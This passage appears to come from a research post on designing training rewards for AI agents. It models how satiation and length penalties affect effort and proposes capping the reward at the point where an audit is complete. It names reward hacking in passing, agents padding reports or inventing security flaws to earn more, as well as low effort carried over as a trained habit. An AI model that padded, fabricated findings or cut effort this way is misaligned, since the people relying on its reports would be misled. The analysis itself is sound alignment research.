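which gives a best effort of *w*² / (400λ²), up to the maximum of 100. With *w* = 0.2 and λ = 0.001, the agent makes the full effort. With λ = 0.005 it makes only 4 units, for a quality of 0.2. The same agent would have made 25 units for a pass-or-fail reward of 1, so satiation would have made its work worse.

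Much therefore depends on why the agent avoids effort. If it dislikes long work only because a length penalty lowers its reward, it should stop caring about the penalty once it stops caring about reward. Even a weak wish to help would then be enough for full effort. But if training has turned the penalty into a habit of finishing quickly, the habit could remain after the wish for reward is gone. Redwood's worry about efficiency concerns this second case.

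Developers could also cap the training reward at the point where the asker would want the agent to stop. For the security audit, an agent would earn the full reward only after checking every place worth the effort and listing the places it left unchecked. Further work would earn nothing, so the agent would have no reason to pad the report or invent flaws. It would still lose most of the reward if it stopped after finding the first three real flaws. Someone would have to work out the right stopping point for each kind of task, and a grader would have to verify that the agent had done the checks.
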